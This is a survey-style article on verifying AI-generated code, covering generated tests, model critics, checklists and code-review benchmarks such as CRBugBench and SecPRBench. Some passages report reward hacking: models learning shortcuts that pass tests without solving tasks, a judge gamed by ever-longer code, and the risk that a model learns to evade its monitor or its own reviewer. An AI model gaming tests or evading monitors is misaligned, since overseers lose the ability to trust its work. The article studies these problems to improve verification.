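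HardTestGen needs known correct programs, which aren't available for newly invented problems. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) studied tests generated without such programs. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, the solutions and the tests, and junior programmers then reviewed 300 Python samples. They judged only 21% of the tests both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests that the junior programmers wrote. The junior programmers' tests can miss bugs too, so some of these solutions may still have been wrong. But senior programmers' tests agreed with the junior programmers' tests far more than the generated tests did.

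Adding more generated tests can make this worse. Gureja and colleagues trained a 7B model only on solutions that passed every test. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the trained model's average pass@1 by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filter removed more of the hard problems. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, and these errors are independent, only 66% of correct programs survive four tests. Counting passes, as with the pass matrix, lets a correct program survive some wrong tests. The trained model did better when the filter accepted solutions that passed 60–80% of the tests, but only if the tests were thorough. With the simplest tests, the looser rule let in more bad solutions and lowered the score on a difficult benchmark by half a point.

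Correct programs can also fail generated tests because the inputs are invalid. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RobustTests. A model writes faulty programs for a problem, and the system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. The model then writes inputs to break these programs, a reference solution supplies the outputs, and a validator discards illegal inputs. In an audit covering about 3,300 problems, the validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests. People who inspected the rest found that about 10% were still invalid.

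With an all-or-nothing reward, one invalid test can leave a correct program with no reward. RobustTests gives 1.1 points for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share passed. Suppose one of 40 tests is invalid and fails every program. The all-or-nothing reward is zero for every program, so the model learns nothing. With the RobustTests reward, a correct program gets 0.0975 and a program that passes half the tests gets 0.05. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so even this small difference favors the correct program. The benefit would mostly disappear if another attempt did pass all 40 tests, because its 1.1 points would be so much larger than the correct program's 0.0975.

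Qwen3-32B scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench after training with RobustTests, compared with 65.3–66.2% after training with four other sets of tests. Most of this gain came from the tests, since replacing the partial-credit reward with an all-or-nothing one lowered the score by only 0.6 points, or by 1.2 points when the researchers also removed the validator. In this experiment, a reimplementation of HardTestGen with about 40 tests per problem did no better than tests that a model wrote directly and checked against a reference solution.

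### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Coding assistants often write a program and then its tests in the same conversation. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) examined what happens when the program is wrong. They collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for problems from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. They excluded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and kept the hardest remaining one for each problem. A model then wrote tests either in the conversation containing the faulty program or in a new one containing only the task description.

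A bug counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written after seeing the faulty program detected about 14% of the bugs, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models detected fewer bugs after seeing the program, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

In a related experiment, the models started a new conversation and received both the task description and the faulty program. Detection was on average 13.2 points lower than when they received only the description. Removing the description lowered it by only another 1.9 points, which suggests that the models worked mainly from the code once they had it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, a summary of the program or a second check of the tests did not reverse the drop.

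Claude Haiku 4.5 detected fewer bugs when it saw the program and checked its own tests, even though it wrote more tests (7,789, compared with 4,374 from the descriptions). Both sets of tests ran over 97% of the lines of code. In many cases, tests written from the description reached the faulty behavior less frequently but detected it more often. The most likely explanation is that a model that has read the program accepts its behavior as correct. For the bracket-counting function, it might choose the revealing input `><`, follow the code, and record True as the expected output. The test would then pass, making the program appear correct. Konstantinou and colleagues also suspect that incorrect expected outputs are the cause, although they did not directly measure how many were wrong.

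UTGen seems to contradict this, because larger models wrote far more useful tests after seeing the faulty program. But its prompt asked for a test that would make the program fail, while Konstantinou's was a more ordinary request for unit tests. A developer who wants tests for existing code should therefore probably ask the model to look for failures, or have it write tests from the description in a separate conversation.

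Hiding the program doesn't help a model that misreads the description. Even the better method, writing tests from the description, missed three quarters of the bugs, partly because the bugs were deliberately difficult. But even on MBPP problems that researchers had reworded to give less information, tests written from the description still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more bugs than tests written with the program in view.

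### Tests that don't measure what the user wanted

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, examines larger training tasks taken from real pull requests. The agent receives a written description of the problem and is graded by the tests that came with the accepted change. Nobody wrote those tests to match the description. Some check features missing from the description, and some require the exact wording of a message, including its spelling mistakes. In other tasks, the description depends on a private discussion that the agent can't read. As a result, the tests can fail correct solutions and pass wrong ones.

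To find such tasks, the team built an agent that explores the repository and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Compared with human labels, the agent's F1 score was 91–95% for clarity and 75–81% for the match, depending on the set-up. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were more often low-quality than tasks it usually solved, so part of their apparent difficulty came from bad instructions or tests. Removing low-quality tasks improved reinforcement learning results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

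During training, a model may also find ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. Some of these shortcuts leave no trace in the final program, so rerunning the tests can't reveal them. The Qwen team added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt and penalizes suspicious behavior. AI agents regularly reviewed new attempts and updated the list of behaviors to look for. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

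| Result of the attempt | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All attempts that passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scored almost 8 points higher on the tests, but it solved far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut. This legitimate success fell sharply late in training while the pass rate stayed high. The same monitor supplied the penalty and the final measurements, so a model that had learned to avoid detection would also look good here. The updates during training reduce that risk but don't remove it.

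Critics can lose their value in the same way. In another of the team's experiments, a judge scored web pages by reading their code and looking at screenshots, and the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated each page in a browser did not reward length, and the model trained with it did better on test tasks. Whether a check stays useful during training seems to depend more on how much of the real behavior it observes than on whether it is a test or a critic.

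### Tests and critics on small programs

Prasad and colleagues compared the two methods directly by having models repair the 170 hard programs with different kinds of help. In the version without tests, the model wrote its own explanation of what was wrong. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed every benchmark test after three rounds.

| Help with the repair | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
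|---|---|---|
| The model's own critique | 16.5 | 32.9 |
| Tests written without seeing the program | 17.1 | 22.9 |
| Tests aimed at the program | 24.1 | 40.6 |
| Tests aimed at the program, after UTGen training | 29.4 | 45.3 |

The 32B model's own critiques were 10 points better than blind tests but worse than tests aimed at the program. A blind test that the faulty program passes doesn't show what to fix, while writing a critique at least requires the model to look for a flaw. Part of the aimed tests' advantage probably comes from the system around them, which votes on expected outputs and discards any revision that doesn't pass more of the tests, neither of which is possible with a written critique.

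UTGen's tests also did better than an 8B reward model, which scores programs by reading them, at choosing among ten programs. On HumanEval+, when Qwen2.5 7B wrote the programs, the tests chose a correct one for 88.0% of the problems, compared with 83.5% for the reward model and 81.6% for picking at random. The tests also did better in the other three comparisons, by 2 to 4 points. However, an 8B reward model is a fairly weak critic, so this result doesn't show how tests compare with a strong one.

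In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) turned existing coding problems into four benchmarks for this kind of comparison, which measure how well generated tests or reward models score and rank solutions of varying quality. They found that models that reason before answering write considerably better tests, and that using more tests makes the ranking more accurate. Both findings suggest that using more computing power after a model has been trained can improve its tests.

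Gureja and colleagues used tests and critics to filter training data. They trained one version of their 7B model on solutions that passed thorough generated tests. For two other versions, GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet read several attempts at each problem and picked one it considered correct, without running any of them. All three performed about equally well, and better than a version trained on solutions that had passed only simple tests.

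However, the filters selected quite different data. The solutions selected by the tests overlapped by only 32.6% with Claude's selections and 32.9% with GPT-4.1-mini's, while the two critics' selections overlapped by 49%. Gureja and colleagues conclude that critics detect signals that tests miss. That may be true, but the overlap could also be low because the filters selected different correct solutions to the same problem.

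Equal results after training don't show that the filters were equally accurate either. In a separate experiment, a model trained on solutions that mostly passed the tests scored only 3 points higher than one trained on solutions that almost always failed, with both sets covering the same problems. If such a large difference in correctness has so small an effect, training results can't reveal moderate differences in filter accuracy.

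### Judging changes to large projects without running them

Running tests is harder in a real project, because each repository needs its own libraries and settings. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, replaced the tests with a checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes about 20 requirements for a good fix, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads a proposed patch and marks each requirement as met or not met. If $s_i$ is 1 for a requirement that is met and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its weight, the patch's score is

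$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The researchers had two models make 16 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and used several methods to choose among the attempts. The table shows the percentage of issues for which the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6 | 49.0 |
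| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Direct score from GPT-5 | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

When used to choose among Qwen3-32B's patches, the checklist achieved 63% of the gain that a perfect chooser would, compared with 38% for the generated tests. Even GPT-5's direct score, given without looking at the repository, did better than the tests. The checklist also cost less, at about $0.29 per issue compared with $0.52 for the tests.

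This reverses Prasad's ranking, and there are at least two possible reasons. The critics were much stronger, since GPT-5 replaced an 8B reward model. The task was also harder for tests, which had to run inside an unfamiliar project and tell similar patches apart. A short test file leaves many patches tied, while 20 weighted requirements produce a finer score. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more, and it doesn't include tests aimed at each patch, which worked best in Prasad's study.

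Raghavendra and colleagues showed the judge only the final patch because an agent's account of its work can mislead a judge. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes judges that relied heavily on an agent's stated thoughts and less on the patch. One such judge approved a wrong patch after focusing on the agent's reasoning. But an agent's record can also contain real evidence, not just confident explanations. The output of commands, for example, helped the judge that Kwok and colleagues used.

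A checklist or score can also serve as a reward in training. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that a judge used this way must classify individual patches accurately and give scores that match their real chance of success, as well as pick the best of several patches. For example, if every attempt at an issue is wrong, a judge that only ranks them will still reward the one it ranks highest.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a 9B model to give such rewards. It reads the issue, a proposed patch and a correct reference patch, and writes two to four questions about what the change should do. Copies of the model search the repository for answers without running the project, and the model then scores the patch. On SWE-bench Verified patches, it scored a correct patch above a wrong one 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4. Without the questions and the search, it did so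 78.3% of the time, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on them.

The next table shows the percentage of issues that a 9B coding model solved before reinforcement learning and after training with different rewards.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| A judge that doesn't search the repository | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
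| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Running the tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Training with Dockerless came within 1.3 points of training with real tests on all three benchmarks. But training with real tests gained only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the two rewards had little room to differ. On the Pro version, training with Dockerless did not improve the model.

Dockerless also depends on tests, because Zeng and colleagues trained it on patches that real tests had labeled and kept only examples in which the verdict agreed with those labels. It therefore learned to equate correctness with passing those tests, as the critics trained on test results did. It also needs a reference patch. Finished pull requests supply one, so the method suits training, but a developer reviewing a fix for a new bug doesn't have one.

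### Different errors and combined checks

One of Raghavendra's examples is a patch that passed the hidden tests even though it was a poor fix. In Matplotlib, a Python charting library, saving a figure with a small inset chart could crash the program. The patch avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero when the needed information was missing. The tests checked that the crash was gone, but the checklist also required the inset to keep its position and size in the saved figure, which the patch did not ensure.

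The same checklist required a particular variable to be assigned before a particular function call, although another fix might work just as well. GPT-5 reviewed patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on their checklists, and rated 54% of the failed requirements useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were mostly too specific, redundant or in conflict with the task. Critics that reject correct programs make similar mistakes.

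The checklist also misjudges some patches. When the researchers compared a patch that passed the hidden tests with one that failed, the failing patch got the higher score about 11% of the time. Running the code settles some questions that a reader can easily get wrong, such as which of two functions with the same name a line will call. It also measures speed directly, while a critic can only estimate how long a program will take. In He's study, 30% of the models' wrong programs failed because they exceeded the time limit.

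Tests and critics make partly different errors, so using both should help. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a simple combination of the checklist and generated tests chose better patches than either did alone. The Qwen team's monitor is another combination, in which tests check the final program and a critic evaluates how the agent produced it. The team's task-quality judge also uses a critic to review the tests before anyone relies on them.

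## Finding bugs in real code changes

A judge that chooses among patches for a known issue, as in Raghavendra's study, can compare each patch with the problem it is meant to fix. Someone reviewing a pull request often has only a title, a short description and the changed lines, and isn't told whether the change contains a bug. Whether those lines are correct may also depend on a function in another file, an outside library or an unwritten convention.

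The reviewer must also decide how many comments to make, whereas judging a short program takes only one verdict. Somebody has to read and check each comment.

### CRBugBench: changes that turned out to contain a bug

Many code review benchmarks compare a model's comments with those of human reviewers. Human comments include questions and matters of taste, and they leave out bugs the reviewers missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses bugs that people confirmed by fixing them. The team, mostly from Microsoft, wanted to know whether models could both write and review code with almost no human supervision. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 popular open-source projects and 800 from two very large private code bases at one company.

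The bugs come from two sources:

- *Caught before merging.* A human reviewer pointed out the bug in the pull request's discussion, and the author fixed it.
- *Caught after merging.* Somebody reported the bug later, and another pull request fixed it. To find the change that had introduced the bug, the researchers looked up which pull request had last edited the lines that the fix altered. This method sometimes blames a change that only tidied the code, so a model checked each match and rejected 432 of 1,168.

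The public part has 500 tasks of each kind. The researchers inspected 40 of the bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected with the available context.

The agent receives the repository as it stood at the time, the change, and the change's title and description. It can search the files and run code. It writes a list of comments, most serious first. Three models from different companies compare each comment with the known bug, and a majority vote decides whether the comment describes it. The main score is recall within the first five comments. The table averages the two kinds of task except where it lists them separately.

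| Model | Comments per review | Found, caught before merging | Found, caught after merging | Found, both kinds | Found by the first comment alone | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 37% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1 | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 37% | $0.62 |
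| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% | 30% | $0.13 |

Claude Opus 5 is about five months newer than Opus 4.6, and its recall is 24 points higher. But the difference shrinks to 6 points if only the first comment counts. Opus 4.6 wrote about two comments per review, so it rarely used all five it was allowed, while Opus 5 wrote six. The score does not penalize extra comments, so a model that writes more of them has an advantage.

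A change of prompt partly supports this reading. When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive review, it wrote 4.7 comments instead of 2.8, and its recall rose from 58% to 64% at 10% higher cost. That is still well below Opus 5's recall, so the newer model's lead does not come only from writing more. With the same prompt, Opus 5 wrote ten comments instead of six, but recall within the first five did not improve. Merging five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its recall by 4.7 points, but at five and a half times the cost.

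### The human figure and the missing false alarms

Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that humans and the best agent together catch 82.1%. Both figures follow from the way the benchmark was built. Half the public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught, and the other half contain one that got past human review. The combined figure is all of the first half plus the agent's 64.2% of the second:

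$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 64.2\% = 82.1\%.$$

With 800 bugs that reviewers had caught and 200 that they had missed, the human figure would have been 80%. The comparison of 71.9% with 50% therefore doesn't show that the agent reviews better than people. The separate rates are more informative. Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed, but it missed a fifth of those they had caught. A team that added the agent to its existing reviews would therefore catch more bugs, but if it replaced its reviewers with the agent, it would miss some that they would have caught.

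Every task contains a known bug, so the benchmark measures recall but not precision. A comment that doesn't match the known bug may describe another real bug or be a false alarm, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between them. The agent's behavior on changes without bugs is also unknown, as it was for CriticGPT.

### Which bugs the agents missed

The researchers used a regression to estimate how each feature of the change and the bug affects the odds of detection, holding the others constant. The clearest influence was whether the bug was visible in the changed lines. The odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times as high as for one that required other files, knowledge of the project or running the code. Agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. They also did worse when the pull request was itself a bug fix, perhaps because they focused more on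 whether the fix worked than on what else it might break. Severe bugs were easier to find, and usability problems were harder. Programming language and project size made no clear difference.

Six leading models opened the file that held the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Gu's much weaker models had made the same kind of mistake when they predicted what a program should return.

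Running the code could expose such errors, but only about 8% of the agents' actions executed anything. Opus 5 ran code slightly more often, which sometimes helped. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them, and found that the code extracted an identifier from only two of nine livestream pages. That run also suggests that the benchmark's restrictions on internet access were incomplete, although an AI-assisted audit of the agents' records found no cheating.

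On the private code, recall fell by as much as 25.5 points. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but this explains just a fifth of the drop. The researchers suspect that private projects require more specialized knowledge. Another possibility is that the models had seen some of the public projects, and even some of the fixes, in training. The private results are probably the better guide for a company with its own large code base, though they come from only two such code bases.

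### Reviewing without a bug report

A second benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), takes its bugs from the issues in SWE-bench, which allows a rough comparison between finding bugs and writing code. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues traced each issue to the pull request that last edited the faulty lines and asked models to review that pull request. The main results cover 174 bugs from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

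Each model reviewed the change either in one attempt or in several rounds, in which it reread its own review and looked for bugs it had missed. It saw the change's title, description and changed lines, but had no tools and could not run code. Three model judges each decided whether any comment identified the known bug, and the detection rates are averages over the three.

| Reviewer | One attempt | With self-reflection |
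|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% |

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%.

The same models are much better at solving issues. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 solves 80.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 also solves 97.0% of the issues in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results of September 2026, but found 71.9% of CRBugBench's public bugs as a reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol solves 96.2% of the issues and found 57.3% of the bugs.

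These pairs of numbers don't show that fixing code is easier than checking it. The solver starts with an issue report describing what goes wrong. According to SWE-bench, annotators reviewed every issue in the Verified set to ensure that its description was clear and the task solvable. The reviewer gets no such report and must find one particular bug among everything that might be wrong with the change. GPT-5.2 wrote roughly nine comments per pull request in its self-reflection runs and still missed two thirds of the known bugs. The solver can also run the project, which Pereira's reviewers could not. Pereira and colleagues warn against comparing their detection rates with SWE-bench scores.

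None of these studies had the same model write the original change from its description to see how often its version contained the bug. That would be a fairer comparison, because it would show whether a model avoids a mistake more often than it notices one.

Some of the low detection rates probably come from the benchmark itself. Pereira and colleagues say they removed bugs a reviewer could not have inferred from the code, but their filtering prompt uses a looser criterion, whether an earlier change might have introduced the bug. They also blamed the pull request that last touched the faulty lines, without the further check that led CRBugBench to reject more than a third of such matches. In one published example, the known bug concerns deleting a database index, but a review comment indicates that the blamed pull request mainly rewrote code in a newer Python syntax. If that change only reformatted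 the faulty code, a reviewer would have had little reason to notice the bug.

Pereira and colleagues also tried to measure precision by having the judges decide what share of the comments were useful. For GPT-5 mini with self-reflection, one judge rated 98% of the comments useful, another 79% and the third 42%. The judges agreed far more on whether a comment described the known bug. Usefulness ratings are also a poor guide to how many bugs a tool finds. On average, the judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, although it found fewer than one in ten of the known bugs.

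### How the choice of bugs changes recall

A third benchmark, c-CRAB, turns human review comments into tests. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues kept 234 comments on 184 pull requests. For each comment, a model wrote a test that failed on the original change and passed once the author had addressed the comment. To score a review tool, the researchers had a coding agent revise the change using the tool's comments, then ran the tests on the revised code.

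Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four tools passed. The human reviewers' 100% again reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, since they kept only human comments that had led the same coding agent to a passing revision.

Most of these comments did not concern faulty behavior. About 82% of the tests check whether the source code has a particular form, and only 18% run it. On one pull request, a human reviewer had asked for a text field without a length limit. Claude Code noticed that the existing limit was too short but suggested a longer one, so the revision failed the test. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1% of the 42 tests that run the code, although Claude Code wrote more than seven comments per pull request and Codex fewer than two. Claude Code's overall lead therefore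 came entirely from the tests that inspect the source code.

The tools did worst on documentation and design, where the right answer often depends on a project's conventions. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful. A low score on c-CRAB therefore mainly means that the tools raised different points from the human reviewers, not that the tools' comments were bad.

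The results are very different for security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a set of 265 changes that each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine large projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. In most cases, the researchers confirmed the flaw with an input that triggered it after the change, but not before the change or after the later repair. A model judge gave credit only if a finding explained the cause of the flaw.

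Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. These four scores are too close to rank. MiniMax M3 came last with 32.5%. All eight agents together found 91.3%. The agents were told to look for security problems, which narrows the search, and the score counts every finding in the report rather than only the first five.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program later freed. All eight agents commented on the right file, but four reported the opposite mistake, that the memory was never freed, and the three GPT agents reported a logic error. A benchmark that gave credit for pointing at the right file would have counted these reports as detections.

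Detection rates within SecPRBench also varied with the kind of flaw. Agents found nearly three quarters of the memory errors on average, but only about half of the logic errors. They found about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in a single file, but fewer than four in ten when it was spread over five or more files.

| Source of the bugs | What the reviewer could do | Recall, weakest to strongest |
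|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, caught before merging | Search and run code | 43.0–79.6% |
| CRBugBench, caught after merging | Search and run code | 23.0–64.2% |
| CR-Bench-v2, traced from SWE-bench issues | Read the change only (except Gemini Code Assist, whose set-up is unknown) | 7.1–33.7% |
| c-CRAB, human comments of all kinds | Depends on the tool | 20.1–32.1% |
| SecPRBench, vulnerabilities | Search the code | 32.5–78.1% |

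Models and scoring rules vary across the table, so differences between rows can't generally be attributed to the bugs alone. The exception is CRBugBench, whose two rows use the same agents and scoring rules. Every agent's detection rate was 15 to 23 points lower for the bugs that human reviewers had missed than for those in the other row.

SecPRBench also tested two systems designed for security review. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing. That could be worthwhile if it avoids enough false alarms, which the benchmark does not measure. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost about ten times the typical amount and produced more findings to read.

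### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described the code reviewer that OpenAI had trained as part of its coding model Codex. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, reasoning that people stop using a reviewer that is slow or raises many false alarms.

This reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, whereas CriticGPT read one short program. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the changed lines. Further training made its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Instructions can adjust how much it reports, from only certain and critical bugs to everything suspicious.

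The team keeps this reviewer separate from the automatic checks it uses to train Codex to write code. Those checks can be oversensitive because no person has to read the problems they flag. They may also have additional information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer has to guess what the developer intended.

The team also gives a formula for the value of a comment. If $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves when it is, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the additional harm of a false alarm, the expected value is

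$$pS - V - (1-p)F.$$

The comment is worth making if this is positive, which means that $p$ must exceed

$$p^* = \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose a real bug would take the developer 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Commenting then saves time on average if the probability that the bug is real is above 15/70, or about 21%, so a comment can be worth making even if it is probably wrong. If catching the bug saves only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/20, or 75%. A reviewer should therefore be much more certain before commenting on a small problem. Even a correct comment wastes time if checking it takes longer than dealing with the bug later would have.

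Checking time can be the largest factor in whether a comment is worth reporting. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code, only to discover after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. If a comment takes an hour to check and catching a real bug saves an hour, the break-even point is 100%, so reporting even a certain bug gains nothing. But bugs in important software can do far more harm than an hour's lost work, and a comment that comes with a failing input would be much quicker to check.

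The formula shows why it matters that CRBugBench doesn't report precision. Of the bugs caught before merging, Opus 5 found 71.2% in its first three comments and 86.0% in its first ten. In 100 reviews, the roughly 280 later comments therefore found about 15 more of the known bugs. If none of the other later comments described a real problem, about 5% of the 280 would be correct, far below the 21% needed in the first example. The true share is surely higher, because a change can contain other bugs, but the benchmark can't show whether it is high enough.

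### How often developers act on the comments

At OpenAI, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. If that were the reviewer's precision, and developers spent 5 minutes checking each comment and lost 10 to each false alarm, the formula would justify commenting on any bug that would waste more than about 18 minutes. But a developer may ignore a real bug, or make a harmless change because it is easier than arguing. The percentage also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

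The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's own code, but the gap could have several causes, including more false alarms on Codex's code or less careful authors. The team monitors the reviewer's effectiveness on Codex's code closely because the same underlying model writes and reviews it, and the model might learn to write code that gets past its own checks.

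Trębacz and colleagues also warn that developers may treat a clean review as a guarantee. They report that fewer merged pull requests have later needed bug fixes, but they give no number and no comparison with a group that worked without the reviewer.

Outside OpenAI, the evidence on daily use is mixed. CRBugBench cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer on average to close.

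### Reviewing on a small budget

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it, because a writer may have to explore many designs while a reviewer only needs to investigate a few suspected problems. To test this, they collected issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, and varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use to find them again. The model found a large share of the serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used. More computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the model's confidence more accurate.

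Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code at every budget, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. This is a problem for the plan, since model-written code is what most needs low-budget checking. A model's errors may be harder for a related model to see, or the known issues in Codex's code may just have been more difficult. The study also included only issues that an earlier model had been able to find, so the results don't show what share of all issues a low-budget review would catch.

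CRBugBench suggests that a thorough review can cost more than writing a fix. Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.8 minutes and $2.97 per review. In Vals AI's tests, the same model took about as long to solve a SWE-bench Verified issue (9 minutes and 37 seconds) but cost only $1.29. Reviews were also more expensive than fixes with the older GPT-5 mini, at about 13 cents each in CRBugBench. A post by SWE-bench (2025) put the cost of a full run with that model at $18, or about 4 cents per issue if the run covered all 500. The tasks, software and reasoning settings were different, and the solver again had a bug report to start from, so these costs are only roughly comparable.

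The two findings are consistent if the first bugs cost less to find than the rest. In CRBugBench, GPT-5.6 Luna found about 36% of the bugs at its lowest reasoning setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. Reviewing every change quickly, with a longer review for large or risky ones, would probably be a better use of a budget than using the highest setting for every change.

### Whether model reviews help expert developers

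CRBugBench also cites an experiment by Tufano and colleagues with 29 developers, in which those who started from a review by ChatGPT found no more of the planted issues than those who started from scratch. They reported more issues overall (11.8 on average, compared with 7.7), but they were no more likely to report the severe ones, and the issues that ChatGPT added were less severe on average. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (optional) to 3 (must be fixed). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and the ones that ChatGPT added averaged 1.6.

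One bug that ChatGPT overlooked was in a number-conversion program that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. By contrast, in one comment ChatGPT suggested explaining the conditions in a method, although Tufano and colleagues considered the code self-explanatory. Both raters scored that comment as low in severity.

The researchers gave some developers the complete list of planted issues and told them a model had written it. These developers usually reported all the issues, which shows that they were willing to accept correct findings and that the main problem with ChatGPT's reviews was the issues they missed.

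Developers spent an average of 57 minutes with the complete list, 56 with ChatGPT's review and 42 with no review, although the differences were not statistically significant. They were about equally confident in all three conditions. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It used GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt on programs of at most 528 lines, so it can't show how developers would do with a reviewer that finds most of the severe bugs.

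Developers may still prefer to see the model's review first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, where developers used one tool that presented a review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first tool, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Showing the review first narrowed attention in Tufano's experiment, and the WirelessCar trial did not measure how many bugs developers found.
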